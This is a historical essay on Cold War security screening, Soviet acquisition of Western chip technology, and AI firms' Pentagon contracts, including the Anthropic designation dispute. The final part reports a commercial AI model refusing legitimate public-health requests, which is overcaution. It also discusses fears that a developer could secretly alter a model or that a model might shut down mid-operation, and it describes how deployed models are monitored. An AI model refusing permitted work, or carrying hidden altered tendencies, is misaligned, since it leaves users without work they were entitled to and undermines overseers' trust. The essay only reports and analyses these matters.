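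Security screening clearly deprived ERCO and Corning of senior people they valued. There is less evidence that it led scientists to avoid military projects. Phelps warned in 1954 that cases like Fort Monmouth might seriously hamper defence research, but that was a prediction. Claude Shannon avoided government posts after the war, though he disliked secrecy rather than loyalty tests.

Self-censorship is even harder to measure. The law review note cites research by the psychologist Marie Jahoda, who found that the programmes had lowered morale across the civil service, although the effect on individuals depended on how they saw their whole situation. Her subjects worked for the government, but company engineers had much the same reasons for caution. In 1954, for example, Greene answered questions about a dinner in 1947, and anyone who knew this had good reason to decline similar invitations.

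Loyalty screening did some harm that brought no gain in security. In 1957 a commission set up by Congress reported on all the government's screening programmes. Liberman (1958), in *Protection of the National Security and Preservation of Basic American Rights*, notes its finding that in a substantial number of civil service cases, an interview with the employee would have made formal charges unnecessary. The commission wanted charges to be detailed, with names and dates, and hearings to be run by trained examiners, including hearings for contractors' staff. Congress took no action on the report in 1957.

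### What the companies did

ERCO and Corning defended their employees without defying the Navy. ERCO's executives testified for Greene. In 1953 its president wrote to the secretary of the Navy, asking to discuss the case in person and assuring him that ERCO would have no contact with Greene until his status was clear. The Navy replied that further discussion would "serve no useful purpose". Corning found a way to keep Condon for three years, and used him as a consultant after he resigned.

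In December 1953, after McCarthy had questioned employees from its plants, General Electric announced that it would suspend any worker who refused to testify under oath about Communist activity.

A company that wanted to dispute the government's decision often had little information. Under a 1955 regulation, officials told it only whether the employee had kept the clearance, unless the employee asked them in writing to give the company a copy of the charges. Even ERCO, which knew the charges against Greene, never saw the evidence.

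### The Supreme Court and the order of 1960

Greene had sued after the 1954 decision. The government's lawyers argued that the loss of his job was an indirect result of protecting secrets, and two lower courts ruled against him. On 29 June 1959 the Supreme Court ruled for him, eight to one. Chief Justice Earl Warren wrote that neither the President nor Congress had explicitly authorised the Defense Department to deprive people of their jobs without letting them confront and cross-examine their accusers. Warren did not decide whether such a system would be constitutional if either had authorised it. Brown's encyclopedia article *Loyalty-Security Programs* describes this as a common way for courts to limit the programmes without settling the constitutional question.

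President Eisenhower supplied the missing authority on 20 February 1960 with *Executive Order 10865* (Office of the Federal Register, 1960). The order gave contractors' employees the right to a statement of reasons, time to prepare, a lawyer, and a written finding on each charge. The Defense Department's rules had already offered most of this, but the order made an important addition, the right to cross-examine people who had made damaging statements on disputed points. It also specified that refusing someone clearance was not a judgement on their loyalty, which may have made it a little easier for them to find another job.

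The new right had large exceptions. An agency head could protect some informants from cross-examination, and could skip the whole procedure if national security required it. Today in Civil Liberties History's *Groups Criticize President Eisenhower's New Security Order for Defense Workers* reports the Workers Defense League's complaint that this made the agency head both prosecutor and judge. Officials could still grant a clearance only if it was "clearly consistent with the national interest", so any remaining doubt counted against the employee.

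In 1961 the U.S. Supreme Court declined to extend the protection it had given Greene to Rachel Brawner, a cook at a privately run cafeteria in the Naval Gun Factory in Washington. The Navy had barred her from the site on security grounds without a hearing, and the Court upheld the Navy's right to control who entered its property. Greene, by contrast, had worked on his employer's premises, and the Navy had in effect closed his profession to him. He returned to the Court in 1964, in *Greene v. United States*, and won compensation for his lost earnings.

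## How the Soviet Union obtained Western semiconductor technology

Joel Barr and Alfred Sarant were engineers who had worked for the Signal Corps and passed American radar secrets to Moscow. In 1953, while Senator McCarthy was looking for Soviet spies at Fort Monmouth, they were in Prague designing an anti-aircraft weapon. They later helped start the Soviet microelectronics industry, which obtained Western technology from agents like them and through journals, purchased samples, exchange visits and illegal trade.

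Soviet engineers could learn the physics of a transistor in a library. They could also buy a finished device and cut it open, but they could copy it only if their own factories were good enough. Manufacturing skill was much harder to obtain, because even Bell's published papers on growing crystals left out details that other American manufacturers needed.

### The first Soviet transistors

Soviet physicists already had experience with semiconductors in 1948. Stafeev points out in *Начальные этапы становления полупроводниковой электроники в СССР*, a review of their early work, that semiconductor devices were in wide use decades before the transistor. In the 1940s S. G. Kalashnikov and N. A. Penin, at a military research institute, observed an effect that might have led them to a semiconductor amplifier. They could not explain it, and missed their chance much as the Purdue group had.

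Soviet engineers made their first point-contact germanium transistor in 1949. By then *Physical Review* had printed Bardeen and Brattain's letter, and *Electronics* had published the dimensions and voltages of a working unit. The bibliography in the Computer History Museum's *1947* also lists a March 1949 article by Becker and Shive in *Electrical Engineering*. The Soviet engineers had very likely read some of this material, and a competent laboratory could build a transistor from it without the help of spies. The American patent came out in October 1950, too late to help them.

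Soviet researchers took longer to make a junction transistor. They built an experimental alloy-junction transistor in 1953, two years after General Electric presented its version at a conference. That same year, the government opened a specialised semiconductor institute in Moscow, now called Pulsar. By then, Americans were wearing hearing aids containing Raytheon's junction transistors.

### Two engineers from Western Electric

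Barr joined the Signal Corps laboratories in July 1940. *Tracking Julius Rosenberg's Lesser Known Associates* (Usdin, 2005) recounts that the FBI matched his signature on a Communist candidate's nominating petition to the one on his civil service application, and the Army fired him in February 1942. Less than a month later he was working on secret airborne radar at Western Electric, which had not asked the Army why he left.

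Barr recruited Sarant, and they microfilmed documents in a Greenwich Village apartment. Alexander Feklisov, one of their Soviet case officers, put the total at more than 9,000 pages on over 100 weapons programmes. He had a motive to exaggerate, but decoded Soviet cables confirm some of the details. The documents included plans for the SCR-584 microwave radar, and Soviet factories were mass-producing copies of it by 1949.

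Usdin argues that their junior jobs made them unusually good sources. The Army divided the design of a weapon among several institutions so that few people would understand all of it. But the engineers who worked out how to manufacture the finished product needed to know how every part fitted together. A former supervisor told the FBI that Barr's department had "complete freedom of the plant".

Sperry Gyroscope hired Barr for a secret missile-defence project, but fired him in 1947 after asking the FBI about a security clearance for him. He went to Europe, and in 1950 Soviet officials moved him from Paris to Prague the day after American newspapers reported the arrest of David Greenglass, another member of the spy ring. FBI agents questioned Sarant for a week that July. He evaded their surveillance and crossed into Mexico with his neighbour's wife.

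Neither Barr nor Sarant could have taken transistor secrets with him. Barr lost his last American engineering job two months before Bardeen and Brattain made the first transistor, and Sarant had left electrical engineering in 1946. In Prague they led a team of about 30 engineers and built a prototype computer that aimed anti-aircraft guns by radar. They had to make their own electronic components because they couldn't buy any. In January 1956 they moved to Leningrad, Sarant as Filipp Staros and Barr as Joseph Berg, where they took charge of a secret laboratory and soon turned to microelectronics. Physics Today (1985), which pieced together their earlier lives, found that people who had known them in America remembered them as competent but not outstanding engineers.

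### Who founded Zelenograd?

Zelenograd, a new town near Moscow, became the centre of Soviet microelectronics. Asia Times (2022) reports that Sarant and Barr proposed the idea in 1962. *The Zelenograd Center of Microelectronics*, by Malashevich and Malashevich, gives most of the credit to Alexander Shokin, the official in charge of the electronics industry. Both Malasheviches worked at institutions in the town, so they may have had a local reputation to defend, but they also knew the first directors there.

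In their account, Shokin was already planning a microelectronics industry when he sent specialists to the United States in 1959 to study planar technology, a way of building transistors in flat layers at the surface of a silicon wafer. He then needed approval from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. Staros's laboratory had a small control computer and a tiny radio that would impress a visitor, so Shokin arranged for Khrushchev to see them on 4 May 1962 and rehearsed the visit with Staros beforehand. Khrushchev liked what he saw, and on 8 August the government ordered construction of the centre.

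Staros became its deputy director for science in 1963. He had expected to be director, rarely attended, and lost the post in 1964. I. N. Bukreev, who ran one of the first institutes, said that Staros's laboratory had given him the country's first four machines for depositing thin films in a vacuum, and he thought his institute would have lost two or three years without them. Bukreev was no admirer of Staros, and complained that he had used his Zelenograd office only three or four times. Given Bukreev's account of the machines, V. S. Sergeev, who ran another of the institutes, can't have been right that the two Americans' technical influence was "zero".

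The two Americans therefore helped Shokin win over Khrushchev and gave the first institutes some useful equipment, which they had developed in the Soviet Union years after they were last inside an American factory.

### Copying American chips

One of Zelenograd's first products was the Tropa series of hybrid circuits, which combined printed films with separate components. According to Malashevich and Malashevich, the designers had only photographs of IBM's circuits, so they had to work out the materials, manufacturing process and equipment themselves. Even when engineers had a foreign sample, they couldn't copy it exactly with Soviet materials and machines, so they sometimes designed a different circuit that did the same job.

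By the 1970s the Soviet Union was systematically copying Western chips. *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985), a report from the US Office of the Secretary of Defense, traced most Soviet integrated circuits to Western originals. One Soviet microprocessor, the KR580IK80A, was a modified Intel 8080A and kept part of its number. Soviet engineers also copied a family of Texas Instruments logic chips and used the copies in missiles and other weapons. From 1969 the Soviet Union and its allies modelled their Ryad computers on IBM's 360 and 370 series, which spared them much of the risk of developing a new design.

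To copy a chip, engineers have to trace its connections, work out how the parts function together, and find processing steps to reproduce it. Studying the chip helps a great deal with the connections but much less with the processing. The National Academies' *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem* (1987) judged that copying densely packed chips was generally unproductive. American companies had found that they needed considerable time to duplicate a product at their own foreign subsidiaries, even when they could send over every process detail and machine.

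Some dates from Zelenograd suggest that its engineers did more than copy. Intel brought out a 4-kilobit memory chip in 1974, and the Zelenograd plant Angstrem followed in 1975. The interval was similar for the 16-kilobit chip, but in 1979 both introduced 64-kilobit chips at almost the same time. A copyist has to wait for the original to go on sale, so if the 1979 date is right, Angstrem's engineers can't have worked only by taking Intel's product apart. But these dates mark the first chips of each type, and Malashevich and Malashevich concede that the Soviet industry was far behind in the number it could make.

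### Journals, conferences and visitors

The Office of the Secretary of Defense estimated that Soviet collectors acquired about 100,000 Western documents a year in the early 1980s, and that about 90 per cent were unclassified. Some of the unclassified documents had once been secret but were declassified automatically after a fixed period. Collectors also went to scientific conferences with assignments. Soviet officials identified at least 35 conferences, including some on microelectronics, as possible sources for military research.

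About 2,000 people from the Soviet bloc visited the United States each year for purposes other than tourism. They could ask questions about details that weren't in journals. Alexei Brudno, a Soviet mathematician and software specialist, recalled in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Secrets Moved East* that Western scientists often showed Russian colleagues papers they would not have given to a NATO colleague who worked for a competitor. When the visitors returned, a panel of KGB experts questioned them.

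Weiss, who worked on technology policy at the White House, describes in *Duping the Soviets* how senior figures in Soviet computing obtained visas to visit the Uranus Liquid Crystal Watch Company on Long Island. Three days before they arrived, they asked to add nearly every American semiconductor and computer firm to the itinerary, too late for the Defense Department to object. Weiss notes that this was legal. American officials did turn down other visits. In each of two years around 1980, they found more than a third of 50 proposals under one academic exchange completely unacceptable.

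An experienced engineer could learn a lot from a short tour, as Texas Instruments had found at Bell, but Texas Instruments also had a licence and permission to ask for help. The Soviet visitors with the most similar access were "acceptance engineers", who spent a year or more at Western factories inspecting goods made for Soviet customers. They could watch the same process go wrong and see how the staff fixed it.

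The scientific bodies that organised open exchanges accounted for about 20 per cent of the Soviet military's fulfilled requests in the late 1970s and early 1980s, but only about 5 per cent of the items that Soviet officials considered most significant.

### Buying a factory in pieces

Manufacturing equipment was more useful than a single chip, because one good machine could help produce thousands of them. Western governments tried to control the sale of such equipment through CoCom, a committee founded in 1949. By the 1980s its members were Japan and all the NATO countries except Iceland.

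According to Hanson's *The Soviet Union's acquisition of Western technology after Stalin*, CoCom kept lists of munitions and atomic goods that companies in member countries were not supposed to sell to Communist countries. A separate industrial list covered goods with both civilian and military uses, which members could approve case by case. In 1985 the British version filled 62 closely printed pages, about 40 of them on electronics, computing and telecommunications, and delegates were reviewing around 100 proposed sales a week. For example, they allowed the sale of advanced machine tools to a Soviet car plant, apparently because nobody could adapt them for military work.

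A shortage of foreign currency also limited Soviet purchases of Western machines. Factory managers wanted them because they were better and came with spare parts, but central planners rationed the currency.

Western export controls changed with politics. In 1974 President Nixon approved the sale of somewhat more powerful computers to Communist countries, but banned sales of the largest ones and restricted the technology for making them. Soviet buyers could legally import electronics-grade silicon until 1980, and they bought hundreds of tons. After Western governments restricted silicon sales, illegal traders supplied it instead.

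Richard Mueller, a West German trader, at one time had more than 75 companies in Western Europe and the United States. Between 1978 and 1983 he delivered computers and chip-making equipment worth at least tens of millions of dollars to the Soviet Union. In late 1983 he tried to send seven VAX computers, which chip designers could use, through companies in South Africa and West Germany. Swedish and West German officials seized much of the shipment, but some of it got through.

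The Soviet Union's illegal purchases in one year of the early 1970s included 30 crystal pullers, 99 furnaces for diffusing impurities into silicon, and 10 machines for lining up the patterns on a wafer, according to the Office of the Secretary of Defense. Over about a decade, the country acquired more than 2,500 major pieces of microelectronics equipment, some of them legally. But Malashevich and Malashevich remember that the intelligence services obtained only tiny quantities, enough "to look and feel". They may be thinking mainly of Zelenograd's first years, while the American figure covers the whole industry into the early 1980s. They may also have preferred to remember what their colleagues built themselves.

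### The Farewell documents

Spies mostly supplied information about weapons, and export licensing would not have stopped William Bell, a radar engineer at Hughes Aircraft. He gave more than 20 highly classified reports to a Polish intelligence officer who posed as a company executive and paid him $110,000 over three years.

The best evidence about the whole effort came from Vladimir Vetrov, an engineer and KGB colonel who assessed what the KGB's technology branch, set up in 1970, was bringing in. He photographed about 4,000 documents for French intelligence, which called him Farewell. President Mitterrand told President Reagan about him in July 1981. Soviet investigators discovered his spying after he stabbed a fellow officer, and he was dead by the end of 1983.

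In an April 1982 report, reprinted in the Congressional Research Service's *Technology Transfer and National Security Issues* (1982), the CIA said that the equipment and know-how the Soviet Union had acquired could, if combined, meet all its military needs for high-quality microelectronics, or half of its total needs. This was an estimate of capacity, and the CIA gave no calculation to support it. To reach that capacity, Soviet managers would have had to bring the machines together, keep them running and find people who could use them. At Zelenograd, shortages of factory capacity forced experimental plants to fill production orders, which left less time for research.

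The 1985 white paper drew on better evidence. Soviet ministries reported every year to the Military-Industrial Commission, which oversaw weapons development, on how foreign documents and hardware had helped their projects. From 1976 to 1980, collectors fully met more than 3,500 requests for such material, about half of them for the electronics and communications industries. The electronics industry alone received over 6,000 pieces of hardware. The ministries for aviation and for armour and optics reported savings of almost half a billion roubles, which American analysts converted into more than 100,000 person-years of research.

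The National Academies panel accepted that the programme was huge but warned that its staff had a motive to exaggerate in reports to their superiors. Soviet managers also tended to inflate savings. The Pentagon's analysts knew this but still thought the figures were conservative, because they left out the cost of buildings and equipment. The panel was more critical of a separate Pentagon study that tried to put a price on the West's losses, and called its methods and conclusions "unconvincing".

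The success rate of Soviet collection is uncertain. Weiss, who read Vetrov's material, wrote that the KGB had met two-thirds to three-quarters of its requirements. The white paper says that all the collectors together met about a third of theirs each year, wholly or in part. The figures may cover different periods, or Weiss may have been recalling the share of fulfilled requirements that the intelligence services met, which was 60 to 70 per cent.

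Weiss also proposed feeding the KGB faulty versions of the technology it wanted. He reports that altered chips ended up in Soviet military equipment. His account is difficult to check because he was describing his own idea and says nobody in the Soviet Union detected the operation. Western governments also used Vetrov's lists to expel or expose about 200 Soviet intelligence officers and their sources.

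### How far behind was the Soviet Union?

| Period | Estimated Soviet lag | What the estimate covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1964–1980 | 0 to 3 years | Types of chip developed at Zelenograd | Malashevich and Malashevich |
| Around 1970 | More than 10 years | Computers and microelectronics | Weiss |
| Mid-1970s | 10 to 12 years | Microelectronics | Office of the Secretary of Defense |
| 1985 | 4 to 6 years | Microelectronics | Office of the Secretary of Defense |
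| 1987 | 5 to 10 years, and not closing | Most technology with civilian and military uses | National Academies |
| Late Soviet period | 15 years | Computers and microelectronics | Roald Sagdeev, quoted by Weiss |

The Zelenograd engineers compared the dates when each side first had a new type of chip, while the American estimates gave more weight to what factories could produce. A country can make a good sample chip in a laboratory and still have too few for its computers. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* forecast no Soviet supercomputer before 1985, nine years after an American company delivered the first commercial one.

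Each side also had a reason to be biased. The Pentagon wanted tighter controls, and a gap that had halved in a decade helped justify them. Sagdeev, a science adviser to the reforming leader Mikhail Gorbachev, had little reason to make the old system look good. The Soviet Union was probably only a few years behind with its best samples and around a decade behind in large-scale production. Even Malashevich and Malashevich think the gap was growing from about 1980, just when the Pentagon thought imported machines were closing it.

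### Did Bell Labs' openness help the Soviet Union more?

Judging by the dates, American industry seems to have gained far more than Soviet industry. Engineers in both countries could read the 1948 papers, and both countries had point-contact transistors within about three years. By the spring of 1952, when Bell taught its manufacturing methods to licensed companies, American factories were making thousands of transistors a month, and Texas Instruments joined them that summer. The Soviet Union had an experimental junction transistor a year later.

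Soviet engineers also followed the Americans in developing the integrated circuit. Jack Kilby built one in the United States in 1958. Yuri Osokin's group at a plant in Riga was producing one in 1962, and engineers in Zelenograd released their first semiconductor chip in 1965, when American companies were already selling chips in quantity. Soviet engineers had access to much the same literature as the Americans, but they couldn't call Bell Labs or hire experts such as Gordon Teal, and they needed an intermediary to buy a furnace from a catalogue.

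Keeping the transistor secret in 1948 might have delayed the first Soviet one by a year or two, but probably not much longer. Kalashnikov and Penin were already working on the problem, and Herbert Mataré and Heinrich Welker had built a nearly identical device in Paris. Bell Labs took the Paris device seriously enough to send a researcher, Alan Holden, to see it in May 1949, according to the Computer History Museum.

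Bell's openness helped the Soviet Union somewhat. The announcement showed Soviet officials that semiconductor amplifiers were worth funding, and from 1958 anyone could buy Bell's manufacturing papers as a book. Soviet engineers may well have learned a lot from it. But the planar process was about to change how manufacturers made transistors, and in 1959 Shokin was already sending people to America to study it.

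### Tighter controls or faster research

American officials who wanted tighter controls thought the West was paying for its own research and then for defences against Soviet weapons that used it. *Stolen U.S. Technology Boosts Soviet Strength, Report Says* quotes Jack Verona of the Defense Intelligence Agency, who called American research a "mother lode" for the Soviet Union. The CIA argued in 1982 that countering the improved weapons cost far more than Western companies had earned from legal sales.

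The best examples of Soviet gains from Western technology involved radar. Soviet officials estimated that documents on the American F-18 fighter had saved them five years in developing their own radar, and research that would have cost $55 million in the United States. But protecting such documents was largely a job for counterintelligence. The National Academies panel ranked espionage as the Soviet military's most valuable source of technology, ahead of illegal trade, and noted that export controls did little to stop it.

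The panel still favoured some controls, concentrated on manufacturing know-how and a few key machines, an approach that a 1976 report by Fred Bucy, a Texas Instruments executive, had made popular. Beyond that, it relied on Western companies to keep innovating quickly, which it thought would make imported technology unlikely to close the gap. Copying might even preserve the gap, because Soviet industry was planning around equipment that was already out of date in the West.

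This argument is stronger for industry than for weapons. A missile designer can often manage with a five-year-old chip, and even Western military equipment often used older electronics than civilians could buy. The panel acknowledged that many Soviet weapons in service were as modern as their Western counterparts, although Soviet factories were years behind.

The Pentagon and the panel did agree that the Soviet Union's own secrecy was holding it back. Soviet laboratories were isolated from one another and from the design bureaus that needed their results, so new ideas spread slowly and scientists repeated each other's work.

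## Defence contracts and classified work at AI companies since 2024

Several companies that build today's most capable AI models began with rules against military use and dropped them between January 2024 and February 2025. By May 2026 the Pentagon had approved AI from eight technology companies for its classified networks. It had also tried to ban a ninth, Anthropic, which had refused to give up two limits on how the military could use its models and was suing.

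### From bans to contracts

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses of its models. That month the company removed those words but kept a ban on developing weapons. In November 2024, Meta allowed American defence agencies and their contractors to use its Llama models. Anyone could already download Llama's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so Meta could forbid military use only through its licence. The change therefore mattered mainly to contractors who intended to follow the licence.

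The same month, Anthropic announced that it would offer its Claude models to American intelligence and defence agencies through Palantir, a data-analysis company, and Amazon's cloud service.

Google adopted its rule against weapons work after staff protested in 2018 against the company's role in Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage for targeting. Tom's Hardware reports that about 4,000 employees signed a petition against it, and Fortune (2026) reports that several resigned. Google let the contract lapse and included the rule in a published set of principles. Palantir took over the work on Maven, which has since grown into a $13 billion programme. Google dropped the rule in February 2025, according to the timeline in Intelligibberish's *Google Hands the Pentagon Its Entire AI Stack for Classified Work* (2026).

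By July 2025 the Pentagon had made awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. The fullest public record of any of these awards is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in Anthropic's lawsuit. Anthropic's award was a two-year agreement to integrate AI across the department. Anthropic was selling the Pentagon a product that already had commercial customers, whereas the Joint Services contract of 1949 had paid Bell Labs to develop a device that still barely worked.

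### What the contracts are worth

The full $200 million award, spread evenly over two years, comes to $25 million a quarter. That would have been about 0.15 per cent of the $17 billion in revenue Anthropic reported for the third quarter of 2026, and 1.8 per cent of its $1.4 billion in revenue for the same quarter a year earlier. In the late 1950s, the government bought more than a third of all the semiconductors American companies made.

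The award is only part of Anthropic's military business, because defence contractors also build Claude into products they sell to the government. Figures for the other companies are scarcer. When the Pentagon announced its agreements for classified networks in May 2026, it did not disclose how much it was paying, if anything, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). Knowledge Hub Media's *The Pentagon's New AI Deal with Google* describes Google's agreement as an amendment to its existing $200 million contract, so the wider access may not have earned Google any extra money.

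An AI company can therefore afford to lose a Pentagon contract much more easily than ERCO, William Greene's employer, could in 1953. But the government can also pressure a company's other customers. Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures against it could cut its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients by 50 to 100 per cent, and its total revenue for 2026 by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers asked the company what the measures meant for them.

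### How a commercial model enters a classified network

When an ordinary customer sends a question over the internet to a model in a data centre, the developer can record it and block the answer. Secret military networks are separate from the public internet, so a copy of the model has to run inside them, on computers provided by cloud companies. The Pentagon grades this hosting by "Impact Level". Levels 4 and 5 cover sensitive but unclassified information, level 6 covers secret data, and level 7 is a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems.

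The developer also needs a facility clearance, the modern form of the company clearance that ERCO feared losing because of Greene. Anthropic received one at Top Secret level after 18 months of vetting. Employees who work with classified material need their own clearances. The government ordinarily gives these only to American citizens, which excludes many researchers at AI companies.

AI companies often go on to make a separate version of the model for government users. Commercial Claude refuses some requests that a government scientist may have good reason to make. In 2025 it refused prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. Military users have had their own Claude Gov models since March 2025. The commercial service has safeguards that can intervene when they detect harmful activity,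 but the monitor on Claude Gov can only record a risk score, which Anthropic cannot read.

Before the Pentagon uses a new Claude model, Pentagon staff and the cloud providers test it on realistic tasks and compare its results with those of people and other models. Anthropic answers their questions but does not run or supervise the tests. Once the model is in use, it does not change, and Anthropic cannot see the prompts, alter the model or switch it off. To update it, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which goes through the same approval process.

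Anthropic's limits on military use existed only in the contract. If an officer had used Claude to track Americans, Anthropic's systems would not have blocked this use or alerted the company.

OpenAI reached a contract with the Pentagon in February 2026. According to *Our agreement with the Department of War*, the company's own account of the contract, OpenAI supplies its models only through the cloud and runs a "safety stack" that includes classifiers, programs that check for forbidden uses. It also promised to provide engineers and safety researchers who hold security clearances. The company says the classifiers let it verify independently that the Pentagon is respecting OpenAI's limits. Cleared staff are presumably essential to this, because colleagues without clearances could not look at a suspicious prompt.

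### Anthropic's two limits

In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, discussed putting Anthropic's Claude on GenAI.mil, its new AI platform. The department asked the company to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without a human decision.

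Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, argued about the wording by email from December to March. Amodei thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to control weapons by itself. He also worried that existing law on surveillance had not been written with AI in mind. American agencies can buy commercial records about people's movements, for example, and a model could combine millions of them into personal profiles far faster than human analysts could.

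On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms into all the department's AI contracts. Amodei published a long essay that month calling for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Hegseth said publicly that the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept his terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress had created for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage military systems. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions.

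Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal" and announced the designation. He added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Read literally, this applied to Amazon, which sells cloud services to the Pentagon and hosts Claude.

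Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. It relied on a four-page memorandum, written the day before, in which Michael called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security. On the morning of 4 March, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received notice of its designation the same day. On 5 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from its systems within 180 days.

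### Two courts disagree

Hegseth had acted under two procurement laws, which sent the dispute to two courts. Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March.

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She struck down the President's government-wide ban, Hegseth's order to military contractors, and the designation under one law. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and that it should have given Anthropic a chance to respond before acting. Like Greene in 1953, Anthropic had lost its access without a hearing. It did not see the documents behind the designation until after it sued.

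The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, heard the case under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. On 8 April it refused to suspend that designation. It weighed what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military's choice of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

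On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority rejected the claim of retaliation. It thought the Pentagon could reasonably worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. (The Clearinghouse gives her view as being that Anthropic did fit the law's definition of a supply chain risk, but that would support the majority, so the summary has probably lost a "not".)

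On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would agree to rehear the case. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch, which is a small basis for a forecast.

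For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems, including any that contractors run for it. Under Lin's ruling, contractors can still use Claude for other work, and civilian agencies can use it too.

### Could Anthropic have sabotaged Claude?

Michael warned in his memorandum that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. But in the California case, Anthropic showed that it could not access a model once the Pentagon was running it, and the government did not contest this. The government's lawyers also conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model.

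The government then argued that Anthropic could secretly alter a model before delivering it. Such a change is harder to rule out, because nobody can fully predict a model's behaviour by inspecting its weights, and the Pentagon's tests might miss a hidden tendency. But OpenAI or Google could do the same, so the government needed a reason to trust Anthropic less than the others.

Michael made several specific complaints. He said that at a meeting on 4 December Anthropic's leaders had told officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of its limits. This is the strongest specific complaint in the record, because no commander would want to depend on a supplier answering the phone. Michael also reported that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, although Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection to it. The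 rest of the memorandum was largely about Anthropic's statements to the press.

Other actions by the government fit poorly with a fear of sabotage. It would make little sense for a department to compel deliveries from a company it suspected of tampering with them, though it could rely on such a supplier for six months while it found a replacement. In April, Anthropic gave government partners access to Mythos, a powerful new model it had not released to the public. Breaking Defense noted reports that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, was using it.

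The appeals court worried that a model might stop working, which is more plausible than deliberate sabotage because the disease-control agency had seen Claude refuse legitimate requests. But that agency was using the commercial version. The two limits in dispute were promises in a contract, and Claude Gov would have kept running if an officer had broken them. The Pentagon could test for ordinary refusals before it approved a model.

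The government has a stronger argument about who should decide how the military fights. Joel Thayer, a lawyer at the America First Policy Institute, which filed a brief for the government, accepted in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but said it can't become part of military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Voters can remove a president who uses AI badly, but they have no such power over Amodei.

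Anthropic agreed that military decisions belong to the government. It had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and Judge Lin accepted that the department could buy from whomever it liked. Thayer's argument is therefore a good reason to end the contract, but a much weaker one for a designation meant for saboteurs, and weaker still for Hegseth's order to other companies to stop dealing with Anthropic.

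### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

OpenAI reached its agreement on 27 February, the day Hegseth announced the designation. Google followed in late April, and Fortune reports that xAI had already accepted similar wording. On 1 May the Pentagon named Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Reflection (a start-up backed by NVIDIA) and SpaceX, which by then owned xAI. It added Oracle a few hours later. Michael said it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner".

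| Company | Permitted use | Surveillance and autonomous weapons | Control of safety settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, before the dispute | Intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and other approved work | Contract bans mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare | Anthropic cannot change a model in use |
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes | Contract bans deliberate surveillance of Americans, and autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control | OpenAI |
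| Google | Any lawful government purpose | Contract states that the AI is not intended for these uses without human oversight of weapons | Google, which must help adjust them if the government asks |
| xAI | Any lawful purpose | No limits known | Not known |

OpenAI claims that its agreement with the Pentagon has more safeguards than any earlier agreement for classified work, including Anthropic's. The parts of the contract it has published are less strict than its summary of them. In the summary, OpenAI promises that its technology will not direct autonomous weapons. The contract forbids this only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If Pentagon policy allows a weapon to operate without human control, this clause does not prohibit OpenAI's model from directing it.

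OpenAI says the contract locks in current laws and policies, so later changes to them would not loosen its limits. The published text cites the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons by its date, 25 January 2023, but does so in a requirement for testing. Other clauses refer to "applicable law" without giving a date.

OpenAI also argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board, which a cloud-only contract does not allow. The argument is convincing for a drone that has lost its radio link. But a model in a data centre could still choose targets for a drone that remains connected, so OpenAI relies on its classifiers and cleared staff in that case.

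On 2 March, OpenAI and the Pentagon strengthened the surveillance terms by adding a ban on deliberately tracking Americans, including with data bought from companies. The Pentagon also confirmed that the National Security Agency and its other intelligence agencies would need a separate agreement. The new wording covers only intentional surveillance, but one of Anthropic's concerns had been that a model might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

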